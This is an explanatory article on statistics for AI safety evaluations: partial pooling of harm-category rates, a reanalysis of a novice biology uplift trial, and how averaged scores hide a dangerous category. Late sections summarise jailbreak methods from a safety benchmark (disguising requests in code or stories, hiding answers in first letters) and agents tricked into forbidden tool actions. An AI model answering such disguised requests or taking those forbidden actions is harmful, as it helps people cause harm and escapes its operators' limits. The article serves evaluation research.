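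NIST used the science questions in GPQA-Diamond to compare three ways of estimating accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The estimates were close, but the mixed model had the narrowest intervals. This added precision depends on additional assumptions, and NIST claims it only for well-specified statistical models.

Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. The models answered each question more consistently on the task about simple tables, but their performance varied more between questions than it did on the task about logical fallacies. An evaluator with money for more testing should mainly write new questions for the tables task, while repeating existing questions would be more worthwhile for the fallacies task.

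The estimated difficulties were also only weakly related to the difficulty labels that GPQA's question writers assigned. Merging adjacent difficulty bands is therefore risky, because the bands may be ordered differently for language models than for people.

### Where these methods came from

Three 2024 papers adapted older statistical methods for small groups to AI evaluation. They tested systems that are now dated, so their results are mainly evidence about the methods.

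Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known, as in the 5.4-point calculation. Instead of pulling every subgroup toward the same average, they pulled each toward its own prediction:

estimate_j = f(x_j) + w_j (y_j − f(x_j)).

A regression produces the prediction f(x_j) from features of the subgroup, such as the wording of its questions, which language model was tested and how confident that model was. The variance τ² now measures how far the true rates are from the predictions, so better predictions lead to more shrinkage.

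The researchers tested four language models on a dozen multiple-choice data sets. They drew 1,000 small samples from each and compared the estimates with the results on the full data. On average, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error 30% lower than separate estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone. Its intervals were about 20% narrower than those of separate estimates, and most had at least 90% coverage.

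The benefit was smaller for groups the size of the developer's. When every subgroup had 50 questions, the median reduction in mean squared error was 14%, or about 7% in typical error. With ten questions, it was 19%, or about 10% in typical error. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, many subgroups were big enough to measure well on their own, and empirical Bayes had a mean squared error 60% higher than separate estimates.

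Fogliato and colleagues give two warnings that matter more for safety than any of these averages. First, evaluators who care about only some of the subgroups should not try to minimise the average error over all of them. This applies to a developer worried about the worst category. Second, their intervals are designed for 95% coverage only on average across subgroups. With eight categories, the average would be 95% even if the intervals always contained the true rate in seven and did so only 60% of the time in the eighth.

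Structured regression, from Herlihy and colleagues, shrinks subgroup estimates by penalizing large effects in a regression. On the diabetes data, it and two simpler shrinkage methods, including empirical Bayes, were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than separate estimates. Structured regression had a small advantage in the smallest groups. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

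Herlihy and colleagues' speech-recognition test shows why the sampling variance has to be right. The data were 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they averaged each speaker's clips and treated the speakers as the independent units, the intervals became much wider, and the method pulled the groups' error rates more strongly toward the average. Treating the clips as independent would have shrunk the error rates too little.

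Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, designed a prior for groups defined by several attributes. For a test that covered harm categories in several languages, it would model a group's true rate as

overall level + harm effect + language effect + effect of the combination.

Each kind of effect has its own variance, so the model can estimate, for example, that results vary a lot between languages but only a little between types of harm. The estimate for a small group, such as fraud prompts in Welsh, can then draw on data from fraud prompts in other languages and from other Welsh prompts. In an experiment with census data, most of the improvement came from the overall level and the effects of individual attributes, while effects for pairs of attributes added little or nothing.

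SureMap chooses the variances with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for estimating mean squared error without knowing the true rates. For the developer's eight equally large categories and a single weight w, it becomes

estimated error = (1 − w)² D + s² (2(7w + 1)/8 − 1),

where D is 37, the average squared distance of the observed rates from 7%, and s² is 13. The first term is the cost of moving estimates away from the data, and the second is the cost of following the noise. The estimated error is lowest at a weight of 0.69, the same as before. Its square root is then 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for no pooling and 5.2 for complete pooling. These are averages over all eight categories, so they don't show that the estimate for category 8 has improved.

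SureMap's main novelty is that it also uses results from other evaluations of the same system. Khodak and colleagues consider several customers who each test the same AI model on their own users. In the census data, where the customers were 50 states and territories, this halved the typical error compared with separate estimates and improved the results for all but two states or territories. On speech recognition, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding even one other customer's results improved on the methods that used a single customer's data.

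This suggests a better target for category 8 than the average of seven unrelated harms. If other organisations have tested the same chatbot, the developer could pull its category 8 estimate toward the rates they found for that category. A high rate in those tests would confirm the problem, whereas shrinkage toward the overall average makes it look smaller. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases results toward less disparity between groups, which can make conclusions about fairness too optimistic.

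### When one category is unlike the rest

That bias is greatest for a category unlike the others. If category 8's true rate is 20%, then with a weight of 0.69 and an average of 7%, its expected estimate is about 16%, or 4 points too low. Shrinkage reduces the average error across categories, but the error that remains for the most dangerous ones is mostly underestimation.

Adding safe categories makes this worse. Suppose one category has an observed rate of 20%, all the others have true rates of 4%, and each has 50 prompts. The model would typically estimate the dangerous category's rate at about 16% with eight categories in total, about 12% with 30, and about 8% with 100. Each added safe category is further evidence that categories are alike, so a developer could bring the estimate under the limit just by broadening the test.

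An unusual category also affects the estimates for the others. Without category 8, the other seven average 5.1%, and the estimated τ halves to 2.7 points. Category 7's estimate then falls from 11.8% to 9.0%, although its own results haven't changed.

### Letting a category stand alone

Statisticians met this problem in basket trials, where one cancer type may respond to a drug differently from the rest. One of their remedies is EXNEX, short for exchangeability–nonexchangeability. It replaces the single common distribution with a mixture:

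θ_j ~ π_j Normal(μ, τ²) + (1 − π_j) Normal(m_j, v_j).

With probability π_j, category j belongs to the family and shares its distribution. Otherwise, it has its own distribution, with a mean m_j and a variance v_j that the evaluator sets in advance, usually wide enough to have little influence. (The θ_j here are usually log-odds.)

The evaluator chooses π_j before the test, and it decides how readily a category can leave the family. The results then update it:

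updated π_j = π_j F_j / (π_j F_j + (1 − π_j) A_j),

where F_j is the probability of the category's results if it belongs to the family and A_j is their probability if it stands alone. The updated weight decides how much of the final estimate comes from the other categories.

Suppose that rates in the family have the same average and spread as those of categories 1 to 7, and that a category outside the family is equally likely to have any rate from 0% to 100%. We model both with beta distributions. The probability of ten unsafe answers in 50 is then 0.33% if category 8 belongs to the family and 1.96% if it stands alone. We give the two cases equal odds at first, so this result lowers the chance that category 8 belongs to the family from 50% to 14%. Its estimated rate would be 11.6% inside the family and 21.2% outside. Weighting these by the chance of each case gives a combined estimate of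 19.8%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is 89%.

If the developer starts with π at 0.9, category 8 still has a 60% chance of belonging to the family after the test. Its estimate is then 15.4%, slightly lower than the ordinary model's 16%, and its chance of exceeding the limit is 64%. The mixture protects an unusual category only if the evaluator gives it a reasonable chance of being unusual before the test.

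A wide stand-alone distribution tends to keep a category in the family, because it spreads its probability over many rates that didn't occur, which lowers A_j. Making the distribution as wide as possible is therefore less cautious than it seems. Starting from even odds, the chance that category 8 belongs to the family would fall from 14% to about 6% if the stand-alone distribution covered only rates up to 40%.

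Separating category 8 can also make category 7 look safer, because the remaining family has a lower average and less spread. It is unclear whether category 7 should stay in that family. If the developer estimates the family from categories 1 to 6, the results favour separating category 7 too, by about 11 to 1.

### Choosing which categories to borrow from

EXNEX has only one family, so a category either shares with all the others in it or stands alone. Multisource exchangeability models allow a category to borrow from some categories and not from others. For category 8, such a model considers every set of other categories that might have exactly the same true rate. With seven other categories there are 2⁷, or 128, possible sets. For each one, the model merges category 8 with that set and calculates an estimate. It then averages the 128 estimates:

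estimate = Σ P(M_k | data) × estimate_k,

where M_k is the hypothesis that set k is the right one, and its weight is its probability given the results. This is outright merging with an allowance for uncertainty about which merger is correct.

Suppose category 8 is compared with each other category in turn, with even prior odds that the two share the same true rate and all rates equally likely beforehand. The probability that they share a rate is then 80% for category 7, 42% for category 3, 24% for each of categories 1, 4 and 5, and 9% for each of categories 2 and 6. The estimate for category 8 would therefore draw most on data from category 7, which also had a high rate, and would fall less than if it drew equally on all seven.

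The 42% for category 3 is uncomfortably high, given observed rates of 6% and 20%. As with the wide stand-alone distribution in EXNEX, treating every rate as equally likely beforehand spreads probability thinly over the possible pairs of separate rates, which makes a single shared rate look better by comparison. If the developer starts with a 10% chance that any two categories have identical rates, the figure falls to about 7% for category 3 and from 80% to about 31% for category 7. With only 50 prompts per category, the starting odds largely determine how much category 8 borrows, so the developer should fix them before the test and report how the chance of exceeding 12% changes under different starting odds.

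## A worked case: pooling five tasks in a biology trial

In a trial of AI help with laboratory biology, the raw result leaned slightly against AI and the partially pooled result leaned in its favour. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied how much access to language models helps people with little laboratory experience succeed, an effect that researchers call uplift. They randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked without guidance on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The preregistered main outcome was completing cell culture, cloning and virus production, the three tasks that the researchers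 call the core sequence.

### Why the trial had too little power

The plan assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. In fact, five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed it. In the table below, the risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's.

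| Task | Planned rates, internet and AI | Internet | AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | not given | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53% and 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 42% and 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
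| RNA quantification | not given | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| Core sequence | 18.8% and 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |

Cloning and virus production were far harder than the plan assumed. For cell culture, the planned rate of 53% was close to the actual 55.3%, although Hong and colleagues describe the actual rate as much higher than anticipated. The plan also assumed that AI would raise completion rates by 27 points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group at cloning and about 14 points better at cell culture. Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) were also too optimistic, predicting completion rates of 12% and 27% in a companion survey.

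So few participants completed the sequence that the groups were hard to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion, and 73% power to detect a tripling. These estimates seem high, because the exact test they used would detect a doubling only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

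The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was significant. Cell culture came closest, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. A one-sided test counts only evidence that AI helps, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks, and a simple correction for four tests would raise that P value to 0.10.

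The researchers also tested whether AI's effect on cell culture differed between kinds of participant, such as those with more and less experience of language models. They found no significant differences, but the trial was too small to rule out large ones.

### Four ways to combine the tasks

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted four statistical models to all five tasks together. The fullest has roughly this form:

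ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_j + b_j x_i + u_i.

Here p_ij is the probability that person i succeeds at task j, and x_i is 1 for someone in the AI group and 0 for someone in the internet group. The term a_j is how easy task j is, b_j is the effect of AI on that task, and u_i is person i's general skill. Two of the four models include u_i and two don't. Within each pair, one model estimates the effect of AI separately for each task, and the other uses partial pooling.

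Including skill matters because the 765 results are not independent, just as several questions about one passage are not. The researchers scored the same 153 people on all five tasks and counted any task a person never attempted as a failure.

Hong and colleagues chose between the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each result from all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the results that occurred, so a score closer to zero is better:

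| | Separate task effects | Partially pooled effects |
|---|---|---|
| Without individual skill | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| With individual skill | −310.8 | −309.0 |

The chosen model had the best score, −309.0, and includes both skill and partial pooling. Adding skill improved the score by about 54, which is overwhelming evidence that people differed in skill. Adding partial pooling, which shares information between tasks, improved it by only about 2, too little to show that it improved the predictions.

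The counts suggest why. The odds ratios for the five tasks, in table order, are about 1.3, 1.8, 0.8, 1.7 and 1.6. If we ignore that the results for all five tasks come from the same people, a homogeneity test gives a chi-square of 2.3 on four degrees of freedom and a P value of about 0.68. The simple estimate of the between-group variance would be zero, which means complete pooling. But this is weak evidence that AI helped equally with every task, since most tasks had few successes. With only five tasks, the prior also matters a lot.

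### What the pooled estimates mean

For the core sequence, the chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, and a 78% probability that AI helps. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within that interval. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, attempted by new participants, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

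The unpooled interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so its upper end is 11 times its lower end. For the pooled interval, the upper end is 3.4 times the lower end. On a logarithmic scale, the pooled interval is about half as wide, a gain that would ordinarily require almost four times as many participants. Much of this gain probably comes from using 765 task results instead of nine completions, rather than from sharing information between tasks. All four models gave broadly similar overall estimates, including the two that didn't share information.

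The three figures measure different things. The raw ratio of 0.79 compares the people who actually completed the sequence. The 1.32 is a prediction about the sequence based on results from all five tasks, including two that aren't part of it. Hong and colleagues give one sentence on how they turned task predictions into risk ratios, and don't fully explain how they combined the three core tasks into one figure. The 1.42 applies to a new task that resembles the five in the trial, not to the core sequence, and a much harder task might not resemble them.

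Active Site's summary blurs this distinction. It reports completion rates of 5% and 7%, describes the confidence intervals as wide, and then gives the best estimate of uplift as between 0.69 and 2.4. That range comes from the pooled model, but a reader could easily take it for the uncertainty in the raw comparison, which is also consistent with AI having cut completion by three quarters.

The four models produced similar estimates of the overall effect but different estimates for individual tasks. This seriously limits their use for judging whether AI helped with cloning in particular. The observed risk ratio for cloning was 0.85, and partial pooling pulls the estimate toward the more favourable results for the other four tasks, whether or not AI helped with cloning.

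Cloning was probably different from the other tasks. In the transcripts, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the language models often gave wrong answers about what to use in cloning. This undermines the assumption that the tasks were exchangeable. The researchers couldn't have used their prior expectations to fix this, because their plan listed cloning as the task where AI would help most.

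### Average uplift and completing the sequence

A modest effect on each task can have a large effect on a whole sequence. In the trial's plan, AI multiplied the success rates of the three core tasks by 1.09, 1.46 and 1.50, an average of 1.35. The assumed completion rate rose much more, from 18.8% to 40.4%, or by a factor of 2.15. The pooled estimate of 1.42 for a typical task is therefore about as large as the task effects the trial was designed around. Hong and colleagues reasonably call uplift of this size modest for a single task, but if it applied to three independent tasks in a row, completions would rise by a factor of almost 2.9. For the same reason, the upper limit of 2.62 for a new task is not an upper limit for a workflow. (The raw interval for the core sequence happens to have the same upper limit.)

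The average uplift can also be high when the completion rate hasn't improved. If nobody can do one step, doubling the success rate at every other step raises the average uplift but leaves the completion rate at zero. The completion rate can't exceed the success rate at the hardest step. In the internet group, that step was virus production, where 11.8% succeeded, so at most 11.8% could have completed the sequence. In the AI group, it was cloning, and the limit was 15.6%.

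Active Site describes the probability of completing the sequence as the product of the three task probabilities. This is true only if the tasks are independent or if each probability is calculated among people who succeeded at the earlier tasks. Multiplying the observed rates gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, or about one person in the internet group and one or two in the AI group. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group actually completed the sequence. People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

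The overlap between tasks also helps explain the raw result. Nine people in the internet group succeeded at virus production, and five of them completed the sequence. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only four completed the sequence, because the other ten had not succeeded at cloning. An average over the five tasks can't show this pattern. With numbers this small, it could be chance, but we would also expect it if AI helped people with virus production and not with cloning.

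### Scoring partial progress

There is another way to get more information from each participant, which leaves the tasks separate. A yes-or-no score treats someone who never started a task and someone who failed at the last step as the same. Hong and colleagues therefore divided each task except micropipetting into five to seven steps and recorded the furthest step that each person reached. They analysed these scores with an ordinal model, which is designed for ordered categories:

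ln(P(Y_i ≥ k) / P(Y_i < k)) = c_k + b x_i.

Here Y_i is the furthest step person i reached, c_k describes how hard step k is to reach, and b is the effect of AI. The researchers fitted this model separately to each of the four tasks, so a good result in cell culture could not improve the estimate for cloning.

The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for every task. In cloning, the AI group had fewer final successes than the internet group (12 against 14), but more of its members reached a late milestone (22 against 18). Across the four tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate wins would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts toward the steps before it.

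The ordinal model still pools across the steps of a task, because it assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. This doesn't seem to hold for cloning, where the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. If the danger comes only from finishing the task, a single odds ratio can hide what happened at the step that matters most. Some early steps, such as reporting that one has started, may also reflect confidence more than ability.

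The scores depend on how accurately the researchers coded the steps. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original coding credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials for cloning, but according to the notebooks, only 29 of them used an approach in their last attempt that could have worked. This could bias the estimated effect of AI if the internet group's scores were not inflated to the same degree.

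The reanalysis also changes the explanation for the failures. Twelve people in the AI group succeeded at cloning, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Bad advice from the language models, not just a lack of practical skill, may have held back many of the others.

### Newer language models

These results all concern the language models of mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If cloning stopped most of the AI group, better advice on that task could raise completion by more than the average uplift suggests. If all 14 people in the AI group who succeeded at virus production had also succeeded at cloning, 18.2% of the group would have completed the sequence, nearly three times the internet group's rate.

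No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The other laboratory study of novices, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found substantial uplift, but on written and computer-based tasks, where practical skill doesn't matter. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and one of its authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposes repeating laboratory trials about every six months.

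The size of a repeat trial should depend on how large an effect would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even without pooling, the raw interval for the core sequence rules out a fivefold uplift for the mid-2025 models. A repeat with about 75 people per group would almost certainly detect a fivefold rise from 6.6% to 33%, but would probably miss a doubling.

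## How a combined score hides a dangerous category

The pooled estimates in the biology trial were a reasonable guide to a typical task and a poor guide to cloning. Safety scores have the same weakness. A combined score is usually a weighted average,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k,

where p_j is the unsafe rate in category j, w_j is that category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Very different sets of category rates can give the same P, and some of them include a category that should stop a release.

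### Dilution

In the invented data, category 8 has only one-eighth of the weight in the overall rate. If the other seven categories stayed the same, the overall rate would not reach the developer's 12% limit until category 8 had 30 unsafe answers in 50 prompts, a rate of 60%.

Adding categories makes this worse. Suppose one category fails on every prompt and each of the others has an unsafe rate of 5.1%. With 14 equally weighted categories, the average is 11.9%, just under the 12% limit. With that many categories or more, a developer who applied the limit only to the average would never catch a single failing category.

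Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both an average and the category rates behind it. Beam is an open-weight language model, which means that anyone can download and run it. Reflection AI tested it on 100 conversations in each of 15 harm categories and gave every category equal weight. On average, Beam refused harmful requests, or helped with something safe instead, 88.9% of the time. The rate was lowest for biological weapons, at 83.3%, and highest for adult sexual content, at 96.0%. Beam therefore failed about 17% of the time in what may be the most dangerous category and 4% of the time in one of the least dangerous. (Reflection AI scores strictly, so an answer that attempts the request but leaves out the harmful details still counts as a failure.)

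Leaving a category out of an average gives it a weight of zero. Reflection AI also tested Beam as an agent that uses software tools, with a simulated user who kept pressing it to do harm. Beam complied in 14.5% of these tests on average, but the average covers only 11 categories. It excludes cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, partly because these are hard to simulate realistically. Reflection AI assesses those risks separately, so readers need those results too.

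### Cancellation

Opposite changes can cancel out in the combined score even when each is statistically significant. Suppose an update to the developer's chatbot cuts the unsafe answers in category 8 from 10 to 2 but raises those in category 2 from 1 to 9. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the decrease and 0.02 for the increase, yet the total is still 28 in 400. The observed rate in category 2 is now 18%, well above the limit.

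Cancellation is often partial, so a combined score can improve while one group's score gets much worse. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender bias and checked whether this affected other biases. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Half of the questions are ambiguous. For example, the model might have to say which of two teachers is bad without any evidence, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include enough evidence to choose.

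When Paraschou and colleagues combined the two halves, accuracy improved for every characteristic in all three models. The separate results for physical appearance were very different:

| Change in accuracy, in points | All questions | Ambiguous | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.45 | −11.02 | +25.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.98 | −14.34 | +20.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.18 | −2.41 | +8.75 |

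One explanation is that training made the models more likely to pick a person, which raises accuracy when there is evidence for the choice but lowers it when there is none. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability, although its combined score for each category rose.

Mistral's accuracy figures from before the training leave out 105 of the 1,576 appearance questions because the model gave no usable answer to them. Counting those as wrong reduces the fall on ambiguous questions from 11.0 points to 7.6, which is still substantial. The Qwen result is less certain because the fall is small and the table it comes from includes an impossible p-value of 1.611. Accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype or went against it, so these results are better evidence of unjustified guessing than of prejudice.

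### Reversal

Paraschou and colleagues call their finding Simpson's paradox. Strictly, the term applies only when the comparison within every group points the opposite way from the combined comparison. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives an example in which university Department A admits a lower share of its applicants than Department B overall, but a higher share of both science and humanities applicants. This can happen if a larger share of A's applicants are in the field where both departments have lower admission rates.

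The same can happen to two chatbots. In this invented example, testers give each model 1,000 prompts, but in different mixes:

| | Routine prompts | Hazardous prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Model B | 5 of 500 (1%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |

Model B has a lower unsafe rate than Model A on both kinds of prompt, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because half of its prompts were hazardous, compared with a tenth of A's.

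Significance tests make the error more convincing. With these numbers, neither difference within a group is statistically significant, but the misleading difference between the overall rates is, at about four standard errors. A larger test with the same mixes would make the overall difference even more significant.

The repair is to apply the same weights to both models, which statisticians call standardisation. With equal weights for the two kinds of prompt, model A's rate is (2% + 20%)/2 = 11% and model B's is (1% + 15%)/2 = 8%. If hazardous prompts have a weight of w, the rates in per cent are

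A: 2 + 18w

B: 1 + 14w.

B has the lower rate for every w from 0 to 1. When one model does better in every group, any shared set of weights gives the same winner and changes only the size of the lead. But standardisation reduces precision. Model A's score now depends heavily on its 100 hazardous prompts, so its standard error rises from 0.6 points to 2.0.

A reversal requires the two models' scores to cover different mixes of categories. It can't happen if both models answer the same prompts and the evaluators score every answer. It can happen when developers compare two versions using records of real conversations, when testers adapt their attacks to each model, or when evaluators exclude unusable answers from one model's score more often than from the other's.

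### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights does decide the winner when each model is safer in a different group. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested four language models on C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark with 538 direct queries and 8,877 adversarial ones. The adversarial queries disguise the direct ones, for example by putting them in code or inside a story, to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.2 was worse on the direct queries and Kimi-K2.5 on the adversarial ones:

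| Unsafe answers | Direct | Adversarial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% | 23.63% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% | 28.43% |

DeepSeek has the better overall score because 94% of the queries are adversarial. If fewer than about 22% were adversarial, Kimi would have the better score. The 22% figure is rough because the gap on direct queries comes from only eight answers.

The 94% comes from the test's design, which includes up to 21 disguised versions of each direct query, and isn't an estimate of how people use chatbots. A company that offers schools a homework helper might reasonably give adversarial queries a small weight, while one whose service attracts determined attackers should give them a large one. Statistics can't determine these weights, because they depend on who will use the system and which failures matter most.

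Equal weights are also a choice. On Reflection AI's test, another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, averaged 85.7%, about three points below Beam. But Muse Glimmer did better than Beam on biological weapons (87.4% against 83.3%) and radiological and nuclear weapons (91.5% against 87.8%). About half of Beam's lead comes from adult sexual content, where Muse Glimmer scored 71.4%. The three categories for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons have a fifth of the total weight, and raising their share to a little over two-thirds would put Muse Glimmer ahead. Someone who cares mainly about mass-casualty weapons might well choose such weights.

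Combined scores on ability tests also hide differences between categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that in 29.5% of model pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports. Some of those reversals may be noise, but someone who needs a model for only one of these areas can't rely on a single ranking.

### Severity

Weights on categories still treat every unsafe answer within a category as equally bad. If h_j is the average harm done by an unsafe answer in category j, the expected harm per request is

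H = w₁p₁h₁ + w₂p₂h₂ + … + w_k p_k h_k.

An ordinary average of unsafe rates is this formula with every h_j set to the same value. In C-SafeQA, "unsafe" covers a wide range of answers. One example is a faithful translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures, which counts as one unsafe answer, just as usable instructions for a serious crime would.

Yang and colleagues also recorded whether each unsafe answer would be of medium or high practical use to someone trying to do harm. They call the share of answers that meet this test the high-actionability violation rate, although it includes medium cases. These are the averages over the four models on adversarial queries, with the last column calculated from the other two:

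| Category | Unsafe | Unsafe and actionable | Actionable share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.59% | 11.33% | 48% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.03% | 11.68% | 51% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.87% | 7.71% | 37% |
| Religious and cult-related content | 20.60% | 10.95% | 53% |
| Unethical content | 19.82% | 8.14% | 41% |
| Risks to minors | 18.58% | 12.12% | 65% |
| Illegal and non-compliant activities | 18.27% | 13.28% | 73% |

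Illegal activities had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven categories but the highest rate of actionable violations. Risks to minors had the second-lowest unsafe rate and the second-highest actionable rate. A developer who used the unsafe rate to decide what to fix first would wrongly leave these two categories until last.

The actionable rate doesn't measure harm, because it counts a useful answer about terrorism the same as a useful answer about a minor offence, though the first could do far more damage. The researchers have also kept their rules for judging actionability private, so outsiders can't check that column. Even so, comparing the two columns shows how much the unsafe rate alone can leave out.

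A single limit for all categories also doesn't account for differences in severity. Suppose an unsafe answer in the developer's category 3 does ten times as much harm as one in category 8. At the observed rates of 6% and 20%, category 3 causes three times as much expected harm per request, yet only category 3's observed rate is within the 12% limit. To treat the two consistently, the developer would have to set category 3's limit at 1.2%. A test of 50 prompts couldn't confirm a rate that low, even if it produced no unsafe answers.

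### When users look for the weak spot

An average over categories describes users whose requests don't depend on where the chatbot is weak. Some users will look for weaknesses and share what they find. If a fraction a of requests moves to the worst category and the rest keep the original mix, the unsafe rate becomes

(1 − a) × average + a × worst.

For the developer's chatbot, this rises from 7% when nobody moves to 20% when everybody does. Persistence widens the gap. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times in category 8 would get at least one unsafe answer about 67% of the time, compared with 30% for someone facing a 7% rate. (Repeated attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figures would probably be lower.)

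The relevant rate depends on what the user wants, so it isn't always the worst one. Someone who wants help with fraud gains nothing from a chatbot's weakness on chemical weapons, so the rate that matters is the one for fraud, which may be higher or lower than the average. The worst category matters most when one harm can substitute for another, as it might for someone who wants to hurt people and doesn't mind how.

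People can switch attack methods much more easily than goals. On C-SafeQA's adversarial queries, the four models gave unsafe answers about 20% of the time on average. The rate was about 6% when the prompt only forbade the model to refuse or give warnings, and 91% when the prompt used a puzzle to hide a short answer in the first letters of separate pieces of text. An attacker who knows about the puzzle has no reason to use the other methods, so the 20% average greatly understates that attacker's success rate. But a short hidden answer may be of little practical use. Ranking methods by success rate alone therefore won't identify the most dangerous one, which combines a high success rate with a harmful result.

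The worst observed rate is partly due to chance, which is a reason to collect more data on that category rather than go back to the average.

### Pooled tests and exploratory breakdowns

Evaluators often have good reasons to pool subgroups. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six language models as agents with access to tools, such as commands for searching patient records. They wrote seven scenarios in each of six fields, most of them designed to trick the agent into taking a forbidden action. Their main measure is the share of runs in which the agent didn't attempt a forbidden action. To see how much this share depends on the standing instructions a company gives an agent, they compared neutral instructions with ones that stressed safety and ones that encouraged tool use.

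For their main tests, they pooled each model's results across scenarios, wordings and repeated runs to maximise statistical power, and they treated the breakdowns as exploratory. Pooling suited their question, and the effects were large. Depending on the model, the share of safe runs differed by 21 to 57 percentage points between the best and worst instructions. Of 18 planned comparisons, 16 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

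A hospital or a software company choosing an agent needs to know how safely it handles their kind of work. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden actions in 80% of runs overall, by far the best result of the six models. Its rate was 98% in the employment scenarios but 49% in the infrastructure scenarios, which involved tasks such as handling passwords for computer systems. The 80% figure would badly mislead a company that wanted an agent to look after its servers.

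A combined score also hides opposite effects that partly cancel out. Naming the forbidden tool in the request, instead of only describing the goal, lowered GPT-5.2's share of safe runs by 10 points overall. It raised the rate of forbidden actions by 21 to 29 points in the pharmaceutical, financial and infrastructure scenarios, but lowered that rate by 19 points in the employment scenarios.

Averaging over models can also hide differences. In Cartagena and Teixeira's table, GPT-5.2 was safe in 38% of infrastructure runs and only 16% of pharmaceutical runs, whereas Claude was safe in 49% and 90%, respectively. These results contradict their statement that the fields have the same order of difficulty for all six models.

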